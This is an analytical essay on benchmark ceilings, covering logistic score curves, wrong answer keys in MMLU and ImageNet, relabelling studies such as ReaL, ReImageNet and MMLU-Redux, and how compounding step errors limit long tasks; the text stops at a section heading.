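| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain from one more unit of ability | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.3% | – | – |
| 1 | 75.1% | 15.8 points | 29 |
| 2 | 85.3% | 10.3 points | 22 |
| 3 | 90.3% | 4.9 points | 13 |
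| 4 | 92.3% | 2.0 points | 6 |
| 5 | 93.0% | 0.8 points | 2.5 |
| 6 | 93.3% | 0.3 points | 1 |

One unit of ability adds almost 16 points in the middle of the curve and only 2 between 90.3% and 92.3%. The slope at any score $s$ is

$$\frac{(s-c)(d-s)}{d-c}$$

so it shrinks in proportion to the distance still left to the limit. Near the top, each extra unit of ability removes about 63% of that distance.

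MMLU can still register growth at this height. The gain from 90.3% to 92.3% is six standard errors, and even the next unit of growth is detectable. Sampling error hides a full unit only above 93%. On a test with 1,000 questions, the same 2-point gain would be only about 1.6 standard errors. Differences in prompts and scoring are a more serious obstacle on MMLU than sampling error, because they can easily shift a score by as much as the gain.

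### Reading the curve backwards on MMLU

The same formula turns a score back into ability:

$$\text{ability}-\text{difficulty} = \ln\frac{s-c}{d-s}$$

This allows a rough check on how much of MMLU's slowdown the curve can explain. The best score was about 68% in mid-2022, 86.4% with GPT-4 in early 2023, and about 88% in mid-2024. How much growth in ability these scores imply depends on the assumed limit.

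| Assumed upper limit | Implied growth, 68% to 86.4% | Implied growth, 86.4% to 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.21 units | 0.15 units |
| 93.5% | 1.63 units | 0.28 units |
| 90% | 2.17 units | 0.61 units |

Under all three limits, growth slowed sharply after GPT-4. With a limit of 93.5%, another 1.63 units would have taken the best score to about 92% rather than 88%. The flattening of the curve therefore explains only part of the slowdown. The questions that models still miss may be much harder than a logistic curve assumes, the true limit may be lower, or progress on this kind of question may really have slowed for a time.

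The table also shows that the last few points are weak evidence of how much ability grew. The final 1.6 points correspond to four times as much growth under the lowest limit as under the highest. Rounding matters too, since the figure of 0.61 becomes 0.91 if "about 88%" was really 88.5%. Anyone hoping to find hidden growth could get a good deal of it by choosing a low limit, so the limit has to come from checking the items.

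### How wrong keys set the ceiling

Suppose that every item has exactly one right answer and that the key is wrong on a share $w$ of them. A model that answers every item correctly will be marked wrong only on those items, so its score is $1-w$. The illustrative limit of 93.5% corresponds to wrong keys on 6.5% of the items. Other flaws lower its score less per item. If two answers are equally good and the key accepts only one, the model will match the key about half the time. If none of the four options is right and the model has to pick one at random, it will match about a quarter of the time.

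For a model that isn't perfect, let $r$ be the share of sound items it gets right and $q$ the share of wrongly keyed items on which it gives the key's wrong answer. Its score is

$$s = (1-w)\,r + w\,q$$

A truthful, perfect model has $r = 1$ and $q = 0$. A model that has learned the key's mistakes has a higher $q$, and can score above the truthful ceiling if it also does well enough on the sound items. It can also outscore a better model. If 6.5% of the keys are wrong, a model that gets 95% of the sound items right and never matches a wrong key scores 88.8%, while a model that gets only 92% of the sound items right but matches half of the wrong keys scores 89.3%.

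*TamilEOT* (2026) introduces a test of whether software can tell when a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished talking, and estimates the test's ceiling from a sample of rechecked labels. Two independent sources of evidence agree on 62.3% of the test clips, where the labels are 99.3% accurate, and disagree on the other 37.7%, where the labels are 93.5% accurate. The weighted average is 97.1%, and a model could score much higher only by agreeing with the labellers' errors. The estimate depends on 197 clips judged by one listener, and three of that listener's judgements turned out to be wrong. A model that scored 98% might therefore have learned to repeat the labellers' errors, or the estimated ceiling might be too low. The best model scores 86.13%, so this uncertainty hardly matters yet.

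Item-level results can reveal wrong answer keys. Stronger models match a correct key more often than weaker models do, but the pattern often reverses when the key is wrong, because weaker models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Land and Bikel looked for this reversal in the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. They fitted each item's curve twice, with its upper limit fixed first at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the items that the second curve fitted better. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those with a clear answer had a wrong key.

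That figure is less certain than it looks, because it relies on GPT-5.4 to identify the wrong answer keys, based on the judgements of several other strong models. Land and Bikel also acknowledge that an item can show the same reversal when strong models all choose the same tempting wrong answer, so they treat flagged items as ones for people to check. When they let the upper limit vary freely for each item, it was above 0.999 for 12,357 of the 19,164 items and below 0.001 for 151. A limit such as 93.5% for a whole benchmark therefore averages many items whose limit is close to 100% with a few that a truthful model will nearly always miss.

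Some models agree with wrong keys unusually often. Land and Bikel's panel included six reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. One, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the suspect keys on preference tests 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have contained the test items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Land and Bikel couldn't examine the training data, so they don't claim to know which.

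A model can also learn an answer key's mistakes without seeing the test. If the same labelling process produced the training and test images, both sets will contain the same kinds of mistake, and a model that learns them in training will repeat them on the test. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) found signs of this on ImageNet. On the mislabelled images, larger networks such as NASNet matched the original wrong labels more often than the smaller ResNet-18 did, but matched the corrected labels less often. Removing the test images from the training data would not prevent this. How much it affects the record of scores depends on how many labels are wrong, which researchers have had to measure by re-examining the images.

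### Whether ability has a unit

So far, "one unit of ability" has meant one unit on the logistic scale. We need to ask whether that unit is a natural one, because the claim that ability grew steadily while the score stayed flat compares growth near the top with growth lower down. The table ranks the same improvements by three common measures. The odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.

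| Change in accuracy | Percentage points | Rise in log-odds | Halvings of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |

Going from 50% to 60% is ten times as large an improvement as going from 98% to 99% in percentage points, but only about a third as large in halvings of the error rate. Log-odds, which is the logistic scale with no guessing floor and a ceiling of 100%, gives nearly the same answer as halvings when accuracy is high. Both measures depend on where the ceiling is. A rise from 90% to 92% removes a fifth of the distance to a ceiling of 100%, or about 0.3 halvings, but more than half of the distance to a ceiling of 93.5%, or about 1.2 halvings.

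Statisticians who work on school exams have argued about this for decades. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, reviews the dispute because American schools use test scores to rate teachers by how much their pupils improve. Such ratings need an interval scale, on which equal differences in scores represent equal differences in achievement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Many users of item response theory believe that the theory provides such a scale.

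The objection is that any rising transformation of the ability scale fits the data equally well if the formula for the curve changes to match. Stretching or compressing part of the scale then leaves every predicted probability the same. In *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, Lord (1974) transformed the scale because harder items tended to have steeper curves in six sets of test data, and a suitable transformation removed the correlation. Under one of his formulas, which Ballou reproduces, the distance from 3 to 4 on the old scale becomes 2.7 times the distance from 0 to 1. Lord saw no firm reason to prefer the old scale to the new one.

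Someone could just as well compress the top of the scale. For example, the expected score is itself a rising transformation of ability, and if we use it as the measure of ability, growth near the ceiling is small by definition. So the answers to one test can't establish that ability "grew as fast as before". Whether ability rose at all doesn't depend on the scale, because no rising transformation changes which of two models is ahead. Further tests can therefore check whether a benchmark hides any growth, but the speed of that growth depends partly on the chosen scale. The same holds for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses logistic curves to place many benchmarks on one scale.

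The objection has a serious reply. Suppose Ben does as well on a harder question as Ann does on an easier one, so that his advantage over her exactly offsets the difference in difficulty. If such trade-offs are consistent across all people and questions, the gaps between questions can be used to measure the gaps between people. Measurement theorists call this a conjoint additive structure. They have proved that it leaves only the zero point and the size of the unit open to choice, provided that the scale keeps the rule of adding a person's value to a question's value.

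These conditions are strict, however. A person who does better than another on one question must do better on every question, and a question that is harder than another for one person must be harder for everyone. The second condition fails when the questions' curves differ in steepness, because such curves cross. Birnbaum reports that questions on five tests, taken by 3,805 people, differed far more in how well they separated strong candidates from weak ones than chance would explain. For AI models, there is also evidence against the first condition. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than their curves predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. The logistic unit is therefore a reasonable convention for comparing a gain at 90% with a gain at 60%, but the data give it limited support.

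### Small gains in accuracy and long tasks

A more practical way to choose a unit is to ask what a gain in accuracy allows a model to do. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider tasks made up of many steps, where a single mistake ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, a task of $H$ steps succeeds with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and solving for $H$ gives

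$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 95% accuracy the task can be about 14 steps long, and at 99% about 69. When accuracy is high, this length $H$ is close to $0.69/(1-p)$, so each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task a model can manage. This makes halvings of error a more useful unit than percentage points for such tasks.

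For the manageable length to double repeatedly from 1 step to 32, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 70.7%, 84.1%, 91.7%, 95.8% and 97.9%. A chart of accuracy would show progress slowing towards a ceiling, while a chart of task length would show the length continuing to double. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short-task benchmarks may give an illusion of slowing progress. Their point differs from the ceiling argument because it requires step accuracy to have risen. If accuracy stops at 95%, the length stops at 14 steps under the formula.

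The formula also assumes that every step is equally reliable and that models never correct themselves. Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a hundred common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. The formula gives that result for a step accuracy of about 95.5%, but the model's accuracy started higher and fell as the conversation went on.

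To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Much larger models largely overcame the effect of length up to 100 turns, but errors in their history still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer were not affected by the errors, even when every earlier total was wrong.

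Independence can also fail in the other direction. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes, or whose errors are concentrated in certain tasks, will complete more long tasks than the formula predicts. For example, if a model's steps are 100% reliable on half of its tasks and 90% reliable on the rest, the average is 95%, but it completes 61% of 14-step tasks instead of 49%. The figures of 7, 14 and 69 steps therefore illustrate how errors compound, but they are unreliable as forecasts for any particular model.

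In a harder version of the task, models had to add up many numbers within a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These gaps on an easy operation show that near-perfect accuracy on short tasks can hide differences between models. But the task supplies all the knowledge a model needs, so it doesn't show that these models differ in the knowledge that MMLU tests. Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world.

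The formula is hard to apply directly to MMLU because the questions are separate items, not steps in a chain, and not all of a model's disagreements with the answer key are mistakes. If every disagreement is a mistake, a rise in score from 90% to 92% increases the manageable length from about 7 steps to 8. If 6.5% of the keyed answers are wrong and the model never agrees with them, the same rise means its accuracy on the sound questions goes from 96.3% to 98.4%, and the manageable length increases from about 18 steps to 43.

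## ImageNet: wrong labels and what the last points measure

ImageNet's ceiling depends on how many of its 50,000 validation labels are wrong. Several research teams have rechecked the images, and the share of labels they reject ranges from under 5% to 18%. Many of the errors stem from the question ImageNet's organisers asked the people who first checked the images.

### The question the checkers answered

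The workers who confirmed or rejected ImageNet's proposed labels didn't know what the other 999 classes were and were told to ignore other objects in the picture. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) tested how this procedure affects the labels. They took ten validation images from each class and gathered about 14 possible labels for each image from ImageNet and the guesses of ten models. Crowdworkers first judged these labels one at a time, as in the original procedure. Other workers then saw the most popular labels side by side, chose one for each object and said which object was the main one.

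Workers who judged one label at a time accepted too many labels. On nearly 40% of the images, they accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's own. Workers who could compare the labels chose far fewer. Few people can tell ImageNet's 24 terrier breeds apart, so if a search engine had returned the wrong breed, the workers doing the original check would probably have accepted it.

The most common problem is that an image shows several objects. More than a fifth of the images in this study (2,156) contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of them, most workers thought the main object was something other than the labelled one. One validation image of a groom and a woman in a gown is labelled "picket fence", for the fence behind them.

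Some classes also overlap. Every African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker", which is a separate class. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the pictures in that class show sunglasses, as do those in the "sunglasses" class. On several such pairs, even the best models of 2020 did no better than chance at telling the two classes apart.

Other labels are plain mistakes. A feather boa is labeled "quill", and a school bus is labeled "passenger car", which would seem acceptable if "school bus" were not also a class. Some mistakes are hard to find. Volkov and colleagues corrected a "Saharan horned viper" to a sidewinder, a very similar American snake, after a reverse image search led them to the photographer, a wildlife biologist in Utah.

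### The relabellings of 2020

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the whole validation set. Six models together proposed about seven labels per image. Where all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it, which left 24,889 images for crowdworkers to check. Five workers judged each proposed label, and a statistical method weighted their votes by how reliable each worker seemed. The resulting labels, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), allow several correct answers per image. They cover 46,837 images and leave out 3,163 for which no label remained.

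In Beyer and colleagues' comparison, each extra point on the old labels went with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. They concluded that the old labels were nearing the end of their usefulness. But errors in the labels would weaken the link between the two scores even if models kept improving. The old labels score 90.0% on ReaL, and two models, BiT-L and Noisy Student, had already reached 90.5%, so matching every old label would have lowered their ReaL scores. Some of the progress was genuine, since human raters who looked at the models' remaining mistakes found fewer clear ones among the better models.

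Beyer and colleagues also argued that top models had learned to predict which of several correct labels ImageNet uses. Pictures of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model choosing randomly among the correct labels would match "desktop computer" only 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time. This comparison overstates the problem, because a search for "desktop computer" tends to return pictures in which the computer is prominent, and a model can fairly name the most prominent object. Even VGG-16, a much weaker network, matched the label 60.0% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues provide better evidence. They looked only at images where people chose a different main object from the labelled one, and found that models still gave ImageNet's label far more often than they would by chance.

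In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, a third team, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), found no weakening. Trained annotators labelled 40,000 images, about half of them from ImageNet's validation set. Three of the researchers checked every distinct answer that 72 models had given, wrote a 400-page labelling guide and asked a dog-show judge about the hardest breeds. The team found that 18.2% of the ImageNet images had more than one correct label. Across the 72 models, accuracy on the old and new labels rose together in almost a straight line, though the team warned that this relationship might not last. The difference in models helps reconcile this result with Beyer's, since the 72 models date from 2012 to 2018 and Beyer's comparison included stronger ones from 2019 and 2020.

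### The mistakes that remained in 2022

Two years later, *When does dough become a bagel?* reported a manual review of the apparent mistakes of a top model, ViT-3B, which scored 89.5% on the old labels. On the 20,000 images that Shankar's team had relabelled, the model made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five researchers examined each one and judged 298 (44%) to be correct, unclear or the fault of a bad label. In one case, the model had labelled a yellow car "taxi" although the car had no taxi sign. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the model was right.

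About 40% of the 378 real mistakes, such as calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle, would look obviously wrong to a person who knew the classes. The panel then reviewed a second model, Greedy Soups, which scored 90.9% on the old labels, and found 249 real mistakes. Its lead over ViT-3B shrank from 1.4 points on the old labels to 0.7 points after the review (98.6% against 97.9%), but it still made a third fewer real mistakes. On a shared set of 1,000 images, both models also did better than the best human labeller, who scored 97.4%. That person was slightly better than the models on objects but worse on animals and plants.

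The same study found that the training set contains exact copies of 797 validation images, or 1.6% of the validation set, each with a different label. This contamination would lower the score of a model that memorised the copies. Many of the images show two objects or an animal from an easily confused breed, and about two thirds of the training labels that the panel could check were also correct. ViT-3B matched the validation label on only 42.5% of these images. Removing the copies and retraining changed its overall score by 0.1 points.

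### ReImageNet

In 2026 Volkov and colleagues, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, published ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 validation images. They trained seven annotators instead of using crowdworkers, and split the classes into 97 groups of related ones so that nobody had to keep all 1,000 in mind. Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through its pictures and wrote a working definition of each class. When a class name didn't fit the pictures, the team usually changed the name and kept the pictures. WordNet's "ear, spike, capitulum", for example, refers to ears of grain, but nearly all the images show corn.

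Annotators then drew a box around each object and chose its class. They could consult suggestions from an object detector and the 20 classes rated most likely by OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text. At first they tried to label everything visible, but the results depended on how far each person zoomed in, so the team limited the task to objects that a viewer notices immediately. In a second pass, annotators return to finished images with the final guidelines and suggestions from multimodal language models, which also take images as input.

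| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid class, the same as the old label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several valid classes, including the old label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One valid class, different from the old label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid classes, not including the old label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No valid class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to 6,036 images, the 12% whose old labels ReImageNet rejects. The annotators found a better label for 4,150 of them, and the other 1,886 show nothing that belongs to any of the 1,000 classes.

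The annotators were not experts on wildlife, and the suggestions may have steered them towards the models' answers. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, gives a more specific reason for caution. It relabelled 625 of the classes, leaving out most of the difficult animals. Annotators then rechecked every image whose label the first pass had replaced. They saw the old label, the new one and the answers of two models, in random order and without knowing which was which. OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with the new label on about half of these images. When a disputed image had a single new label, the annotators dropped that label entirely 50.6% of the time.

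Corrections from a single pass are therefore unreliable on the hardest images. The second pass for ReImageNet was still under way at publication, and Volkov and colleagues expect only minor changes from it. Their expectation may be optimistic, though an abandoned correction doesn't necessarily mean the old label was right.

### What a truthful classifier would score

Suppose that ReImageNet's labels are correct and that a classifier always names something that really is in the picture. It matches the old label on all 28,685 images in the first row of the table and on some share $m$ of the 15,279 in the second row. It can't match a label that names something absent, so its score is

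$$\text{score} = \frac{28{,}685 + 15{,}279\,m}{50{,}000}$$

A model that always chose a valid label when one existed would score 87.9% if its choice always matched the old label where that label was valid ($m = 1$). On the 1,886 images with no valid class, a forced guess at the nearest class would sometimes match the old label. Even if every such guess matched, the total would be 91.7%. OmniVec2's record is 93.6%, so judged by ReImageNet's labels, some of its points must come from naming objects that aren't there.

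A truthful classifier would score much lower than 87.9% in practice, because it has no reason to prefer the old label when several are valid. About half of the pictures with several valid classes have two, a quarter have three and the rest have more. If the second row of the table has the same mix, choosing at random among the valid classes gives an $m$ of about 0.39 and a score of 69%. A more sensible policy is to name the main object, which would score about 79%, because people in the study by Tsipras and colleagues agreed with ImageNet about the main object in roughly 70% of pictures with several objects. A score of 91% therefore requires knowing how ImageNet labels its pictures as well as recognising what they show.

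The value of such knowledge depends on whose labels are right. The relabelling teams disagree widely, as the table shows for two models. EVA-02, a specialised classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled images, has the highest score in a widely used public collection of vision models. GPT-5.4 is a multimodal language model from OpenAI. The scores on the new labels exclude images for which a team found no valid class.

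| Labels | Images covered | Old labels rejected | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50,000 | – | 90.7% | 71.3% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 4.5% | 96.3% | 78.2% |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | 12.1% | 91.4% | 77.6% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 15.4% | 91.4% | 77.5% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 18.0% | 84.7% | 73.9% |

The most careful reviewers rejected the fewest labels. The two highest rates come from crowdworkers, who often can't confirm a dog's breed even when the label is correct, so those rates are probably too high. Shankar's team studied the classes at length and tended to let ImageNet's own pictures define them, which would make the team more forgiving. If only 4.5% of the labels are wrong, the ceiling for a classifier that always gives the true label rises to 95.5%, and no published model has passed it. The 12% figure is a reasonable middle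 estimate, but it depends on how one distinguishes a wrong label from a loosely defined class.

### Whether the old labels understated some models

Every set of new labels narrows the gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02, by between 1 and 9 points. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models on the 48,114 images with at least one valid class, counting any valid class as correct. The table shows five of the models. SigLIP2-g matches images to text and was not trained specifically on ImageNet's labels. The last two columns cover only images with a single valid class.

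| Model | Old labels | New labels | New labels, where the old label was right | New labels, where the old label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | 80.92% | 46.11% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | 78.88% | 45.71% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74% | 88.99% | 94.23% | 42.60% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.82% | 90.52% | 96.00% | 36.30% |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | 96.91% | 35.58% |

GPT-5.4 gains 5.1 points from the new labels, while EVA-02 gains 0.05. On the 2,763 images in the last column, the usual order reverses, with GPT-5.4 first of the ten models and EVA-02 last. Some reversal would appear even if no model had learned ImageNet's mistakes, because the old labels on these images are wrong by definition and any model that tends to agree with old labels loses points. The annotators had also seen suggestions from multimodal language models, which could have biased the new labels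 in those models' favour.

A small test with expert labels avoids the second problem. An expert had relabelled four classes from the weasel family (weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets), where only 70% of the old labels on 159 usable images were right. Kisel and colleagues found that switching to the expert's labels raised accuracy from 73.6% to 80.5% for EVA-02, from 64.2% to 84.3% for GPT-4o, and from 67.9% to 91.8% for the largest SigLIP 2 model. With the expert's labels, GPT-4o leads EVA-02 by only six images, which could be chance, but SigLIP 2 leads it by 18.

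The way researchers ask a multimodal language model for its answer affects its score even more than the labels do. The model writes free text, which someone has to convert into one of 1,000 classes. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 625 images, using the old labels. It scored 74.7% when the prompt listed all 1,000 class names, 99.6% when it chose from four options with the three wrong ones drawn at random, and 90.7% when the wrong options were chosen to be easily confused with the right one. Sending images in batches of the same class raised its accuracy by about ten points over mixed batches, because the model tended to repeat its answer. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, often gave names that weren't on the list. Its score rose from 43% to 62% when the researchers let it answer freely and matched the answer to the nearest class name.

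The old labels understated the accuracy of multimodal language models relative to specialised classifiers, probably by about five points, but that doesn't explain most of the gap. GPT-5.4 trails EVA-02 by 18.8 points on the old labels, by 13.7 on the new ones, and by 16 on images where the old label is the only correct one. Some of the remaining gap may come from converting GPT-5.4's free-text answers to class names, and some is probably a real weakness at fine distinctions.

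### Whether the late gains of specialised classifiers were real

EVA-02 scores almost the same with the old and new labels, but the set of images it gets right changes substantially. On the 31,250 images that Kisel and colleagues relabelled, it scored 90.13% with the old labels and 90.04% with the new ones. Only 84.37% of the images were counted as correct under both. Nearly six points of its old score therefore came from answers that are wrong under the new labels, and about as many points of its new score came from answers that are correct only under the new labels.

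All of these rejected answers fall on the 2,972 images where the annotators replaced the old label. Dividing each model's count of rejected answers by 2,972 gives the share of those images on which it repeated the old label.

| Model | Old labels | New labels | Right under both | Points the new labels reject | Repeated the rejected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.40% | 82.36% | 72.79% | 3.6 | 38% |
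| SigLIP 2, largest | 84.14% | 87.12% | 79.61% | 4.5 | 48% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.17% | 88.91% | 82.69% | 5.5 | 58% |
| EVA-02 | 90.13% | 90.04% | 84.37% | 5.8 | 61% |

Not all six points can be treated as learned errors. GPT-4o repeated the rejected label on 38% of these images, presumably because many wrong labels are natural confusions and some of the corrections are wrong. EVA-02 exceeds GPT-4o by about two points, which is a better guess at what it gained by learning ImageNet's labeling habits. However, the six points leave out images with no valid class, because Kisel and colleagues count every answer to those as correct. The scores that Volkov and colleagues report with and without such images imply that EVA-02 gave the old label on about 75% of them, compared with about 40% for GPT-5.4.

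Comparing two specialised classifiers tests progress more directly. EfficientNet-L2, the Noisy Student network, was among the best of 2020, and EVA-02 came later. On the 625 classes, EVA-02 leads by 1.96 points with the old labels. Of these, 0.28 points come from matching old labels that are wrong under the new set. Another 0.55 come from images where EVA-02 gave the old label and EfficientNet-L2 gave a different answer that was also correct under the new set. The remaining 1.13 points, or 58% of the lead, are a gain on the new labels. The proportion is almost the same on the full validation set, where EVA-02 leads by 1.51 points on the old labels and 0.86 on the new. The hand review in *When does dough become a bagel?* put the real part of Greedy Soups' lead at about half.

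So a little over half of each late percentage point of accuracy was probably real improvement at the task. That is less than the headline scores suggest, but it still removed a substantial share of the remaining errors. On the 28,685 images with one valid class and a correct old label, EVA-02's error rate is 3.1%, compared with 4.0% for EfficientNet-L2. Learning ImageNet's wrong labels can't account for that difference. On images with a wrong old label, EVA-02 does slightly worse than EfficientNet-L2.

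However, when Volkov and colleagues tested models on 38,628 cropped images, each containing a single labelled object, EVA-02's lead over EfficientNet-L2 shrank to 0.5 points, and SigLIP2-g beat both. Crops are unfamiliar to classifiers trained on whole photographs, so these results may reflect framing more than recognition. These studies also didn't rescore the models that set the records after 2022. The climb from 91.0% to 93.6% could reflect better recognition, closer imitation of the old labels, or both, and nobody has published a comparison that would show which.

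### Label errors in ImageNet's derived test sets

Developers have used the same public validation images for years to choose between versions of their models, so even a gain on correctly labelled images might not carry over to new ones. Researchers have built several test sets that use ImageNet's classes with other images, but many of these also have label errors. *When does dough become a bagel?* sampled 100 of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2, a set of photographs collected by copying ImageNet's original procedure. In 47 of them, the model was right or the label was at fault, about the same rate as on ImageNet itself.

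Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels in six derived sets without relabelling them. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer. On ImageNet, such shared answers were wrong only 2% to 5% of the time by the new labels. On the derived sets, they disagreed with the label 5% to 15% of the time, and the researchers attributed the excess to labelling errors. For ImageNetV2 this gives

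$$(11.15\% - 4.74\%) \times 6{,}801 \approx 436$$

wrong labels among 10,000 images. The same calculation gives 433 among the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier model failed on them, and 2,861 among the 50,889 drawings of ImageNet-Sketch. For ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, toys and other depictions, it gives only 456 among 30,000.

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, since they leave out every image on which the two models disagreed. That holds only if shared answers are as reliable on the derived sets as on ImageNet. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose pictures were chosen because they mislead models, so two models can easily make the same mistake. The comparison also counts any valid class as correct on ImageNet, whereas a derived set may list only one, so some of the excess will come from pictures with several correct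 answers. The estimates for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R are easier to believe. Errors of a few percent matter little when models differ by 20 points on such a set, but they could determine the order of models a point or two apart.

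## MMLU: flawed questions, leaked questions and the last points

MMLU's answer key has errors too, and its questions came from public websites, where developers could easily collect them as training data. Errors in the key lower scores by marking correct answers wrong, and a model trained on leaked questions can score higher than its ability warrants. Both faults matter most at the top of the scale, where the leading models are only a few points apart.

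### The MMLU-Redux audit

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) describes how 14 experts checked 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 drawn at random from each of the 57 subjects. This set is called MMLU-Redux. The experts searched online for each question's original source and, if they found none, looked for evidence in textbooks or on official websites. They first judged whether the question and its options were clear. If so, they decided how many options were right and whether the answer key was correct.

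After weighting each subject by its size, the audit puts the share of flawed questions at 6.49%.

| Fault | Share of MMLU | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | An astronomy option shows 10 to the power of 16 as 1016 |
| No right answer | 0.62% | A copying error in a psychology question turned 0.12 into 0.42 |
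| Several right answers | 1.54% | In a logic question, the key accepts one formula and rejects an equivalent one |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | A virology answer recommends sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola |

Many of the faults arose when someone copied a question from its source. One question on logical fallacies presents an argument that Timothy is spoiled and therefore inedible, but omits the instruction to name the fallacy. Some chemistry questions originally had five options, and whoever cut them to four removed the correct answer.

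Virology has the highest share of flawed questions, with 57 out of 100, followed by logical fallacies with 26 and college chemistry with 25. Nine subjects had none. Professional law contributes more to the total than virology because it has 1,534 questions. With 18 flawed questions in its sample of 100, it would account for about 276 of the roughly 910 flawed questions in MMLU, compared with about 95 for virology. The flawed law questions usually have more than one defensible answer, and they often omit which jurisdiction applies.

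The 6.49% estimate has a 95% interval of about 5.5% to 7.4% from sampling error alone, and most of that width comes from the 100 law questions. The experts' judgement adds uncertainty too. Three of them independently checked five subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether a question was flawed at all, kappa was 1.0 for formal logic and 0.95 for college chemistry, but only 0.67 for virology.

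### What removing the flawed questions did to the rankings

Gema and colleagues compared the scores of ten leading models of mid-2024 before and after removing the flawed questions. In virology, the average score rose from 58% to 91%. The models had looked poor at virology mostly because the questions were flawed.

The changes in rank are less convincing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th place in virology to joint first, but the 16th place was among all models on HELM, a public leaderboard, and the joint first was among only the ten. Among those ten, it started eighth. Only 43 sound virology questions remained, and each of the ten models answered 37 to 40 correctly, so one or two answers could determine most of the order.

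In college chemistry, GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22nd place to joint first after the flawed questions were removed, and its score went from 53% to 76%. The subject has exactly 100 questions, and the experts checked all of them and found 75 sound. The scores therefore amount to 53 right answers on the full set and 57 on the sound questions alone. Removing questions can't add right answers, so the two scores must come from different runs or different scoring, and some of the change in rank has nothing to do with bad questions.

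### Why the ceiling is not 93.5%

A model with perfect knowledge is certain to miss only the 1.42% of questions whose answer key is wrong. When several options are right or none is, it can still match the key by luck. The ceiling would be 93.5% (100% minus the 6.49% of questions that are flawed) only if the model missed every flawed question.

Unclear questions are harder to judge. A model can probably work out that it should name a fallacy in the item about Timothy, since the options are all fallacies, but it may be unable to recover a missing equation. MMLU's ceiling would be about 95.2% if a perfect model could only guess on unclear items, and about 97.3% if it always matched the key on them.

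A model that has memorised mistakes in the answer key can score higher still. Gema and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones. But in both subjects the most common flaw is that several answers are right (11 of 18 flawed questions in law and 9 of 13 in logic). A model may match the key on such questions without having memorised it, by picking the same answer as the question's writer.

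Virology is a better test for memorisation, since 33 of its 57 flawed questions have a wrong key. If the ten models' average of 58% also holds for the 100 questions in the sample, the models matched the key on about a third of the flawed ones. That is a little better than guessing, so they had probably not memorised much of the virology key.

### Newer models on the corrected questions

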